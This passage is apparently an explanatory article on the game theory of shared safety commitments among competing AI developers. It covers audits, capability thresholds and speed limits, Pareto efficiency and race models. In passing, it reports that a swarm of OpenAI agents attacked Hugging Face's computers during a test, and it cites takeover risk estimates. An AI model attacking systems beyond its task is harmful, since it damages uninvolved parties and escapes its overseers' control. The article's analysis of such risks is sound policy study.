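# Efficiency of Shared Safety Commitments Among Competing AI Developers

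## Shared safety commitments and how developers value their outcomes

A shared safety commitment is a rule on safety effort, disclosure or speed that several competing AI developers pledge to follow. Developers here are the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers compete for customers and for the lead in capability, but they also share a risk, because an accident or an attack with one company's system can hurt everybody.

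A rule that lowers the shared risk may also change which developer leads. One developer can then gain while another loses, and economists have no accepted unit for comparing the gain with the loss. People still call such rules "better" or "efficient", sometimes on valid grounds that require no common unit and sometimes by assuming one without saying so.

### Four kinds of commitment

Safety controls are measures a developer applies to its own systems, such as monitoring a model during training for signs that it could help with a cyberattack, or blocking its access to outside networks. An audit is a check, usually by someone outside the team, that the controls work. Developers can promise each other to use controls and audits without agreeing on what any model may do or when it may be released.

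A shared capability threshold is a conditional rule. In the version described by the law firm Holland & Knight, a developer whose model demonstrates capability X, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, must obtain certifications Y and Z of the model's alignment (roughly, that it does what its makers intend) before developing or deploying it further. The rule therefore burdens the developer about to reach X first and places no burden yet on those far from it.

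Disclosure commitments require a developer to report what a model can do, where it fails, and which incidents it has caused, all of which the developer could otherwise keep to itself. The last kind of commitment limits how fast developers move from one generation of models to the next. The limit can be a waiting period or a cap on something that contributes to progress. Holland & Knight list three things that could be capped: the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

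In practice, these kinds of commitment overlap. If a threshold requires certifications that take three months to earn, it acts as a three-month speed limit on any developer that reaches it. A mandatory pre-release audit can have the same effect. The name of a commitment is therefore a poor guide to whether it slows anyone down, which depends on how long compliance takes and who has to wait.

### What developers proposed and agreed in 2026

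In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public letter. They said that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also said that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the frontier. They did not ask anyone to pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

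Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, went further in September. Two things had changed his mind, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained. Since roughly the summer AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in the middle of a test, had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, an unrelated company. Amodei proposed three steps, each of which needs the consent of more parties than the one before:

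1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected parts of this to need government support, because competition law may stand in the way.
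3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is mostly auditing, with some disclosure. The second step introduces speed limits. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He also claimed that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Because commercial advantage is relative to competitors, one developer can gain it only if another loses it. His claim therefore amounts to saying that developers' competitive positions would stay the same, which would be true under some forms of pacing but not others.

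On 29 September President Trump and representatives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes the terms, each company undertakes to run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, empower an internal team to check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. These four commitments concern controls and audits, and none of them limits speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is voluntary, and according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it carries no penalties,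 assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and does not specify exactly what an auditor must test.

The signatories have since set themselves deadlines, following a meeting with White House officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January deadline.

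In a second agreement, in November, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, which is a form of auditing, and to give early warnings. They also agreed to disclose their frontier models' capabilities, limitations and risks, to develop and follow common technical standards, and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign.

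OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* put the hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027. The companies' talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader slowdown, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable.

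So far, speed limits on AI development have only been proposed. Early in September, the state lawmakers behind three frontier AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes one version, in which a developer must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for a threshold scheme, with shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans and proof of safeguards before each further step. According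 to the Ya Libnan article, there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### The company as a single decision-maker

Whether a commitment is good for a developer depends on what the developer wants. Economists usually assume that a developer has preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes it prefers one or is indifferent between them, and that its rankings are never circular. A utility is a number assigned to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers.

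Companies fit this assumption badly, because founders, staff and investors may all want different things. According to Ya Libnan, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely in 2026, while both companies meant to continue. Even people who signed the same letter disagreed about its aim. The Decoder cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but who signed because he considers a planned approach better than a panicked one. Investors have other motives. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, count the profit motive among the obstacles to a slowdown and note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading towards very large share offerings.

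Treating a developer as one agent assumes that it ranks outcomes consistently. But if three factions inside a company decide by majority vote, the company can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each faction's own ranking is consistent. Such a company has no preferences in the economist's sense, so the question of what makes it better off has no answer. The single-agent assumption is a fair approximation where a chief executive or a board can make and enforce decisions, and a worse one where staff can leave in large numbers or shareholders can replace the board.

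### A leader and a follower

Take two developers, a leader and a follower, and suppose that each cares about one thing only: being the commercial leader in a world that has escaped an AI catastrophe. Let *s* be the chance that no catastrophe happens, which is the same for both. Let *w* be a developer's chance of ending up as the commercial leader, given that none does. Each developer's utility is then

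*u* = *s* × *w*.

One of the two developers will lead, so their values of *w* add up to 1. Safety can rise for both at once, but if one developer's chance of leading rises, the other's falls.

Five outcomes are possible. In a *race*, both developers go as fast as they can. Under *audits only*, they accept controls and audits but keep racing, so safety improves a little and each developer's odds of leading stay the same. In an *equal slowdown*, both slow down and the gap between them remains. *Catch-up* is as safe as an equal slowdown, but the follower uses the slower period to catch up with the leader. In a *leader pause*, only the leader stops for a while, and the follower overtakes it.

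| Outcome | *s* | *w*, leader | *w*, follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Audits only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Equal slowdown | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Catch-up | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Leader pause | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The numbers, including the 0.40 chance of catastrophe in a race, are invented and are not forecasts or estimates for any real company. The formula is also crude. It gives a developer that comes second in a safe world a score of zero, the same as in a catastrophe, and presumably no actual company sees things that way. But it does capture the trade between safety and position. For the leader in a race, audits that raise the chance of a safe outcome from 0.60 to 0.70 are worth as much as a rise in its own chance of leadership from 0.70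 to about 0.82, since 0.70 × 0.70 and 0.60 × 0.82 both come to about 0.49.

### The default, and why it might be a race

Gains and losses are measured against the default, which is what would happen without the commitment. In the example, the default is the race. The default can differ from the situation on the day before signing, as the White House accord shows. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* found that the accord's commitments do not appear to go much further than existing ones; Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had both already said that they would embed outside evaluators. If the companies would have kept those earlier promises anyway, most of the auditing belongs to the default, and the accord has added little so far. What a company would do alone also belongs to the default. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic postponed the first training stage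 of its next model by six weeks, and a delay that would have happened without any agreement is not a benefit of one.

Game theory gives one reason to expect a race by default. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. If both developers are racing and the leader pauses alone, its payoff drops from 0.42 to 0.38, so it keeps racing. The table has no row for a follower that slows down alone, but if this raised *s* from 0.60 to 0.65 and cut the follower's *w* from 0.30 to 0.25, the follower's payoff would fall from 0.18 to about 0.16, so it would keep racing too. If those are the only alternatives, the race is an equilibrium, although both developers would prefer the equal slowdown.

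Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the real companies' situation as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. A true prisoner's dilemma also requires that each party do better by racing when the other has slowed down, and neither the Axios description nor the July letter shows whether this is true of AI developers.

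Suppose, in the example, that both developers have slowed down equally and one breaks the agreement, so that *s* falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The leader gains from a breach only if its chance of leadership rises above 0.84 (0.63 divided by 0.75). The follower's threshold is 0.36. If breaking the agreement alone would raise each developer's chance above its threshold, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the slowdown will collapse unless someone can punish a breach. If it would do so for neither, the equal slowdown is a second equilibrium alongside the race. Each developer will then keep to the slowdown as long as it is confident that the other does, but they lack that assurance. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei calls the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, would help a good deal in that case. They would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer may break the agreement even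 though it knows that its rival is keeping it.

### What the numbers mean

One of two ways to read a column of payoffs is as ordinal utility, where the numbers show only the order in which a developer ranks the outcomes. The leader ranks equal slowdown first, followed by audits only, catch-up, race and leader pause. The follower ranks leader pause first, followed by catch-up, equal slowdown, audits only and race. Any other numbers in the same order would represent these rankings equally well, so squaring all of the leader's payoffs would lose no information.

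Cardinal utility also records how a party ranks gambles. With the payoffs in the table, the leader is indifferent between having audits only for certain and taking a gamble with a one-third chance of an equal slowdown and a two-thirds chance of a race, since one third of 0.63 plus two thirds of 0.42 is 0.49. Squaring the payoffs keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes this preference. Audits only is then worth 0.240 and the gamble 0.250, so the leader would take the gamble. The zero and unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so multiplying all of a developer's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves all its preferences over gambles unchanged.

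The two columns therefore have no common unit, even though the same formula generates both and both run from 0 to 1. Moving from race to leader pause lowers the leader's payoff by 0.04 and raises the follower's by 0.39, but this doesn't show that the follower's gain is about ten times the leader's loss. If all of the follower's payoffs were divided by a hundred, they would still describe the same company, making the same choices among outcomes and among gambles, but its gain would be 0.0039, a smaller number than the leader's loss. Deciding which is larger requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about how much one party's gain matters relative to another's loss, and neither developer's preferences provide a basis for it.

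A probability of 0.50 is the same for every developer, so changes in their chances of commercial leadership can be compared directly. Under catch-up, the leader's chance is 20 percentage points lower than in a race, and the follower's is 20 points higher. Comparing what those points are worth to each developer is harder. Both payoffs are 0.45 under catch-up, but one developer might be a start-up that will fold unless it leads, and the other a division of a large, profitable company that will do well enough in second place.

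## The difference between an improvement and an efficient outcome

An observer who cannot compare the developers' payoffs can still rank some outcomes. *Pareto Optimality*, a set of game theory lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, likens the problem to maximizing revenue without knowing the currency of each payoff. If one payoff rises from 5 to 6 and another, in a different currency, rises from 2 to 3, revenue has gone up at any exchange rate. If one rises and the other falls, the observer can't tell whether revenue has gone up without knowing the exchange rate.

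### Definitions

Take two outcomes, *x* and *y*, and write *u*ᵢ for the utility of party *i*. Moving from *x* to *y* is a Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if

*u*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every party *i*, and *u*ⱼ(*y*) > *u*ⱼ(*x*) for at least one party *j*.

An improvement is strict if every party gains, and weak if at least one party is indifferent. For example, a commitment would be a weak improvement if it gave the follower more than it gets in a race and the leader exactly its race payoff of 0.42. The leader would then be indifferent between signing and refusing.

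An outcome is Pareto-efficient if it is feasible and no other feasible outcome is a Pareto improvement on it, even a weak one.

Each inequality has the same party on both sides, so the definitions use nothing but each developer's own ranking.

### The five outcomes compared

| Outcome | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Improvement on the race? | Efficient among the five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
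| Race | 0.42 | 0.18 | | No |
| Audits only | 0.49 | 0.21 | Yes | No |
| Equal slowdown | 0.63 | 0.27 | Yes | Yes |
| Catch-up | 0.45 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| Leader pause | 0.38 | 0.57 | No | Yes |

Audits only is a strict improvement on the race, but it is not efficient, because an equal slowdown would give both developers even more. A commitment can therefore benefit everyone who signs it and still fall well short of what they could have had.

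*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a large shortfall of this kind in a model of three identical laboratories. The laboratories race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each laboratory to raise its spending on safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power would lower that chance to 53.6 percent. A common limit on capability research would lower it to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario, and the other figures depend on it, so they illustrate the shortfall but do not measure it.

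Leader pause is efficient because it gives the follower 0.57, more than any of the other four outcomes does. But it gives the leader 0.38, down from 0.42, so the leader would refuse to sign. An efficient outcome is not necessarily one that everyone would consent to. It can even give one developer everything it wants and its rival nothing.

The five outcomes form ten pairs, and the Pareto test ranks only four of them. Audits only, equal slowdown and catch-up each beat the race, and equal slowdown beats audits only. In the other six pairs, one developer gains and the other loses. Equal slowdown and catch-up are one of these six, so choosing between them requires another principle, such as a bargaining rule.

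Audits only and catch-up are another such pair, although catch-up is efficient and audits only is not. The leader prefers audits only, by 0.49 to 0.45. If developers agree in stages, a leader that would accept catch-up as an alternative to a race would reject it once audits had become the default.

### Mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls the two moves in the game cooperating and defecting. For AI developers, cooperating means slowing down and defecting means racing. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. The table lists the leader's rank first, with 4 for a developer's best outcome and 1 for its worst.

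| | Follower slows down | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Leader races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma compares one player's payoff with the other's. The two payoffs of 3 mean only that each developer ranks mutual restraint second.

Mutual restraint is one of three Pareto-optimal outcomes in this game, although people often call it "the" Pareto optimum. The other two are those in which the leader or the follower races alone. The developer that races alone gets its best outcome, so any change would make it worse off. Only the mutual race is inefficient, because both developers prefer mutual restraint to it. Jackson and colleagues call this the paradox of the prisoner's dilemma: the equilibrium is the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.

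Mutual restraint is the only outcome in the table that improves on the mutual race. People who argue for restraint should appeal to that rather than to efficiency, because an argument from efficiency works just as well for letting one developer race alone.

Mutual restraint may not be efficient if developers can randomize. Suppose that racing alone is worth 8 to each developer, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 1, and slowing down alone 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but tossing a coin to decide who may race alone is worth 4 to each developer on average, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. Even without a shared coin, each can expect 3.25 if both independently race with a probability of one quarter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a prisoner's dilemma "pure" if mutual cooperation is efficient even when players can randomize. When both players face the same payoffs, this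 requires mutual cooperation to be worth at least the average of defecting alone and cooperating alone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes conditions under which two AI firms both earn more by taking turns pushing ahead than by permanently keeping to a safe pace together.

### The case for universal restraint

Supporters of a general slowdown usually claim that every developer, including the leader, would be better off than in a race. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, gives one of the fuller versions of the argument. It needs four premises:

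1. The shared risk in a race is large.
2. Every developer counts that risk when it compares outcomes.
3. Restraint by all of them lowers the risk.
4. No developer's competitive position worsens by so much that the loss outweighs its gain in safety.

If all four are true, universal restraint is a strict Pareto improvement over the race. In the example, restraint raises *s*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, for both developers, so both payoffs go up if neither one's chance of leading changes. The argument is valid, so the dispute is about the premises.

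Whether the risk is large enough to make mutual restraint better for both developers depends on what they lose by delaying. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to build AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country has an even chance of being first whether both accelerate or neither does, so accelerating together only adds a shared risk. Because they lose nothing by delaying together, any risk, however small, makes mutual restraint better for both.

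In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits grow with capability, so a firm that holds back gives up some of that growth. If the risk is low enough, two evenly matched firms both prefer racing forever to pacing forever. Game theorists call this kind of game Deadlock, in which both players defect and both prefer that outcome to mutual cooperation. So people who disagree about the size of the risk may be disagreeing about whether restraint offers the firms any joint gain.

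Dasdan concedes that the more tenuous premise is that developers take the danger into account, since they may discount it or believe that they can control advanced AI whatever experts say. A company that believes it has this control thinks a catastrophe is likely if its rivals win and unlikely if it wins itself. Racing may look safer to that company than restraint, provided it expects to win.

The evidence that developers take the risk into account is largely what their leaders have said. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". Such remarks are weak evidence of how a company weighs the risk against launching sooner.

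Gan raises what looks like the same problem, that each laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed creates and its rivals bear the rest. This explains why laboratories choose to go too fast, but it does not count against the premise. If every laboratory slows down, each benefits from its rivals' restraint as well as its own, so it may well prefer restraint by everyone to a race by everyone.

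Dasdan also argues that even developers who ignore catastrophe altogether would save on duplicated research, bidding wars for staff, and data centres that a better algorithm could make obsolete. These savings are real, but a developer that expects to win the market may value winning it far more.

**Does restraint lower the risk?** In Gan's model, danger comes both from training a stronger AI model whose properties are still unknown and from having an AI model of a given strength in use. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each level for longer. Under Gan's main assumptions, where the two sources contribute equally in a race, the benefit of the extra research outweighs the longer exposure, so slower development is safer. But if all the danger comes from AI models in use, and would be the same at every level of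 capability without safety research, slowing down increases the total risk. One reason is that Gan assumes the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts everywhere, so getting there sooner shortens the exposure. This case deserves less weight if the danger is expected to continue after that point.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their model, that speed and risk may be unrelated. Participation also matters in Gan's model, because if a single laboratory adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

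Dasdan assumes that universal restraint preserves developers' relative positions. An equal slowdown does so by definition, but a pause by the leader, which is also a form of restraint, does not. Dasdan gives three replies to a developer that prefers to race because it expects to win. A catastrophe would hit the winner too, and a lead may not last. Also, nobody knows in advance who will win, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 when it matched much better funded rivals.

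The reply about catastrophe is the strongest, since it gives even a certain winner a reason to care about safety. The reply about uncertainty proves less than it seems to, because developers can all be unsure of winning and still have very different chances. In the example, the leader has only a 70 percent chance of winning, yet it rejects the leader pause, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40 percent to 5 percent. Abraham and colleagues add that competitors may differ in what they would gain by coming first and in how well they could push the risks onto others. Either difference could turn a general improvement into a loss for somebody.

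### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Dasdan holds that racing is the best choice for each developer whatever the others do, but also claims, in reply to those who hope to win, that the expected value of winning is negative even for the victor. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the second were true, a developer whose rivals had all slowed down would have no reason to race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* develops this thought for two sides that each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes, and each side's payoff is zero. A side that builds alone wins, unless it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. Let *q* be the chance of losing control, *W* the value of winning and *D* the harm from a catastrophe. Building alone is then worth

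(1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *D*,

which is negative if *q* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. Below the threshold the sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, which is the consideration that people who see an arms race tend to stress.

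Abraham and colleagues find a similar dividing line. Let *A* be the value of being first, *B* the value of being second, *x* the chance that a country is first if it alone keeps to the slower pace, and *c* the shared harm from acceleration. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and suffers *c*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 20. If *c* is 10, a country does better by accelerating, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, neither wants to accelerate as long as it trusts the other not to. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise describes firms that, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition.

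These arguments do not refute the case for restraint, although they are sometimes taken to, because each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is also each side's favourite outcome, so it is the only efficient one.

That last result holds only if there is just one way to slow down. Real developers could choose among an equal slowdown, a catch-up and many arrangements in between. Even if they all dreaded a race, they could disagree about which one to adopt, and several could be efficient.

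### Efficient among which alternatives?

We can tell whether an audits-only outcome improves on a race by comparing just those two outcomes, but whether it is efficient also depends on what else is feasible. Adding a new option can therefore make an efficient outcome inefficient.

Catch-up, for example, is efficient among the five outcomes, but not if the two developers can bind themselves to a lottery with a 30 percent chance of an equal slowdown and a 70 percent chance of a leader pause. The lottery gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.455 and the follower 0.48, both higher than the 0.45 that each gets from catch-up. However, the lottery needs strong enforcement, because if the draw is a leader pause, the leader gets 0.38 and would rather go back to racing for 0.42.

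An inefficient agreement can become efficient when better options are ruled out. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and nobody can punish a breach, they can sign a slowdown agreement, but each will have an incentive to break it. If audits can be enforced and no kind of slowdown can, an audits-only agreement is efficient among enforceable agreements, even though both developers would prefer an equal slowdown. Economists call this constrained efficiency. The White House accord could be efficient in this sense, as the best that six companies could get from a voluntary text without penalties, and still be much worse for all of them than an agreement backed by a regulator.

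Which agreements are enforceable depends partly on how soon developers learn of each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only punishment for breaking a slowdown is that the other firm starts racing too. If each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead before the rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, a joint slowdown survives only if the delay is short enough. Evaluators who report promptly on unreleased models could therefore make a slowdown enforceable without changing any developer's preferences. The audits-only outcome would then no longer be efficient, although it would be exactly as good for each developer as before.

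The law also limits what developers can agree on. Amodei expected that competition law might prevent common limits on speed. If it does, an agreement without such limits may be efficient among lawful agreements, but a legislature could change that by permitting agreements that include them.

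## How competitive position enters the developers' payoffs

A commitment is an improvement only if no developer ranks it below the default, and each developer's ranking depends on how much it minds losing ground to a rival. In the two-developer example, losing ground means a drop in *w*, the developer's chance of becoming the commercial leader. Real companies can have several reasons to mind losing ground.

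### Three reasons to mind a rival's progress

Developers may be competing for a prize that only one of them can win, such as a dominant share of the market. If so, one developer's progress lowers the others' odds of winning. A developer that loses may still be a valuable company, so how much it fears losing depends on how much value it would keep.

A developer can also lose profit as a rival's model improves, even if no developer ever wins outright. In an invented example, the leader earns $12 billion a year and the follower $3 billion while the follower's model is well behind, and each earns $7 billion once the models are level. The leader loses $5 billion but the follower gains only $4 billion, because competition pushes prices down and customers keep the difference. Unlike the odds of winning a single prize, which always add up to one, the developers' profits need not have a fixed total.

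Finally, a developer may dislike a rival's success in itself, perhaps because it distrusts the rival's leaders. It would then give up some of its own prospects to hold the rival back.

A company can refuse the same deal because it would lose a prize, because it would lose profit, or because it objects to its rival's success itself, so these motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Money can compensate for a lost prize or lost profit, but it does less for a company that objects to the rival's success.

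### How much position a developer will trade for safety

Suppose a commitment raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from *s* to *s*′ and changes a developer's chance of leading from *w* to *w*′. The developer accepts if its new payoff is at least as high as its old one, so if *s*′ × *w*′ ≥ *s* × *w*. Dividing both sides by *s*′ × *w* gives

*w*′ / *w* ≥ *s* / *s*′.

The developer's new share of the odds, divided by its old share, must be at least the old survival chance divided by the new one. This condition compares each developer's odds only with its own earlier odds, so it involves no interpersonal comparison. It also applies to profit if *w* stands for a developer's expected profit in a world without a catastrophe.

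If an agreement raises the probability of survival from 0.60 to 0.90, each developer accepts it only if it keeps at least two-thirds of its original odds. The leader then needs at least 0.467 and the follower at least 0.20, so both accept any agreement that leaves the leader's odds between 0.467 and 0.80. Equal slowdown, which leaves the leader at 0.70, and catch-up, which leaves it at 0.50, are both in this range. The leader pause raises survival to 0.95, which lowers the leader's minimum to 0.442, but the leader refuses because it would get only 0.40.

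The developers' minimum odds add up to *s* / *s*′, which is less than 1 whenever safety improves, so some division of the odds is better than the race for every developer, however many there are. The smaller the safety gain, the narrower the range of such divisions. If audits raise survival only to 0.70, the acceptable range for the leader's odds is 0.60 to 0.743, and catch-up odds of 0.50 are well below it.

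The range is this narrow partly because the example treats second place in a safe world as worthless. If second place were worth half as much as first, the leader would accept a chance of finishing first as low as 0.133 in return for a survival chance of 0.90, and the follower would accept any chance of finishing first. The leader would even agree to the leader pause.

### A contest for a prize under a shared hazard

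Gan's working paper, cited earlier for its estimates of catastrophe risk, combines a commercial prize with a shared risk. Three identical laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research, and that share stays constant. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. The more computing power a laboratory devotes to capability research, the sooner it develops AI that surpasses human scientists.

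Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. If laboratory *i* arrives after *T*ᵢ months, its chance of winning is

*p*ᵢ = *e*^(−κ*T*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(−κ*T*ⱼ),

where *e* is the base of natural logarithms and the sum runs over all laboratories. Economists call this a logit contest. Only differences in arrival dates count, and κ measures how much they count. If κ is zero, the prize is a lottery in which speed earns nothing. If it is very large, whoever arrives first is nearly certain to win. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a head start of one year multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent.

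A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three. If there is none, each laboratory is worth *B*, and the winner receives a prize Π on top, which Gan sets at three times *B*. A laboratory's payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (*B* + Π × *p*).

The discount rate *r* is 0.25 percent a month. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe can happen, and its sum over the whole period is the cumulative hazard. Reducing the cumulative hazard by 0.01, which Gan writes as 1 percent, makes survival about 1 percent more likely than it was.

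Suppose the three laboratories are level and one of them considers arriving a month later.

1. Its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. Since the prize is worth 3*B*, what it can expect to own in a safe world falls from 2*B* to about 1.95*B*, a loss of 2.5 percent.
2. Waiting costs another 0.25 percent in discounting, so the total cost is 2.75 percent.
3. The laboratory produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay brings only a third of the safety that a month's delay by all three would bring.

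Delaying alone is therefore worthwhile only if a month's delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. For *N* laboratories, this hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to own, here one half. A common rule delays all of them together. Nobody's odds change, the full reduction in hazard counts, and the only cost is discounting, so the hurdle is just *r*, or 0.25 percent. A racing laboratory demands 33 times as much safety for a month of delay as the three would demand if they decided together.

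| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan describes these values as illustrative calibrations. The 75 percent and the 18 months both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research. The hurdle of 8.3 percent therefore follows from an assumption about how hard the laboratories race and cannot serve as evidence for that assumption.

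The share of the danger attributed to the prize depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. If the only change is that speed stops affecting the prize, 91 percent of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule disappears. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the prize accounts for only 39 percent. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent, and the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. Competition for position makes a race faster in either case, but it is the dominant explanation only if the risk is high.

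Gan also considers laboratories that publish all their capability findings immediately. None of them can get ahead, because each laboratory's research moves everyone's arrival date equally. Each therefore chooses the pace that a common rule would set, even without such a rule. In practice, publication takes time and laboratories would keep some research private, so some of the competition would return. The White House accord does not change the racing hurdle, because it does not limit capability research.

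### When one laboratory is ahead

Gan's common rule maximizes the laboratories' total payoff, excluding their customers. Adding payoffs normally assumes a common unit, which is harmless here because the laboratories are identical. Each has one-third odds with or without the rule, so what is best for the total is best for each laboratory. If one laboratory were ahead, the total could rise while that laboratory's payoff fell.

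Arithmetic with Gan's numbers shows when this happens. In this example, a laboratory has probability *p* of winning the race, and the rule would give every laboratory a one-third chance. *B* is 1, the prize is 3, and the race lasts 18 months whatever *p* is, so the discount factor is 0.956.

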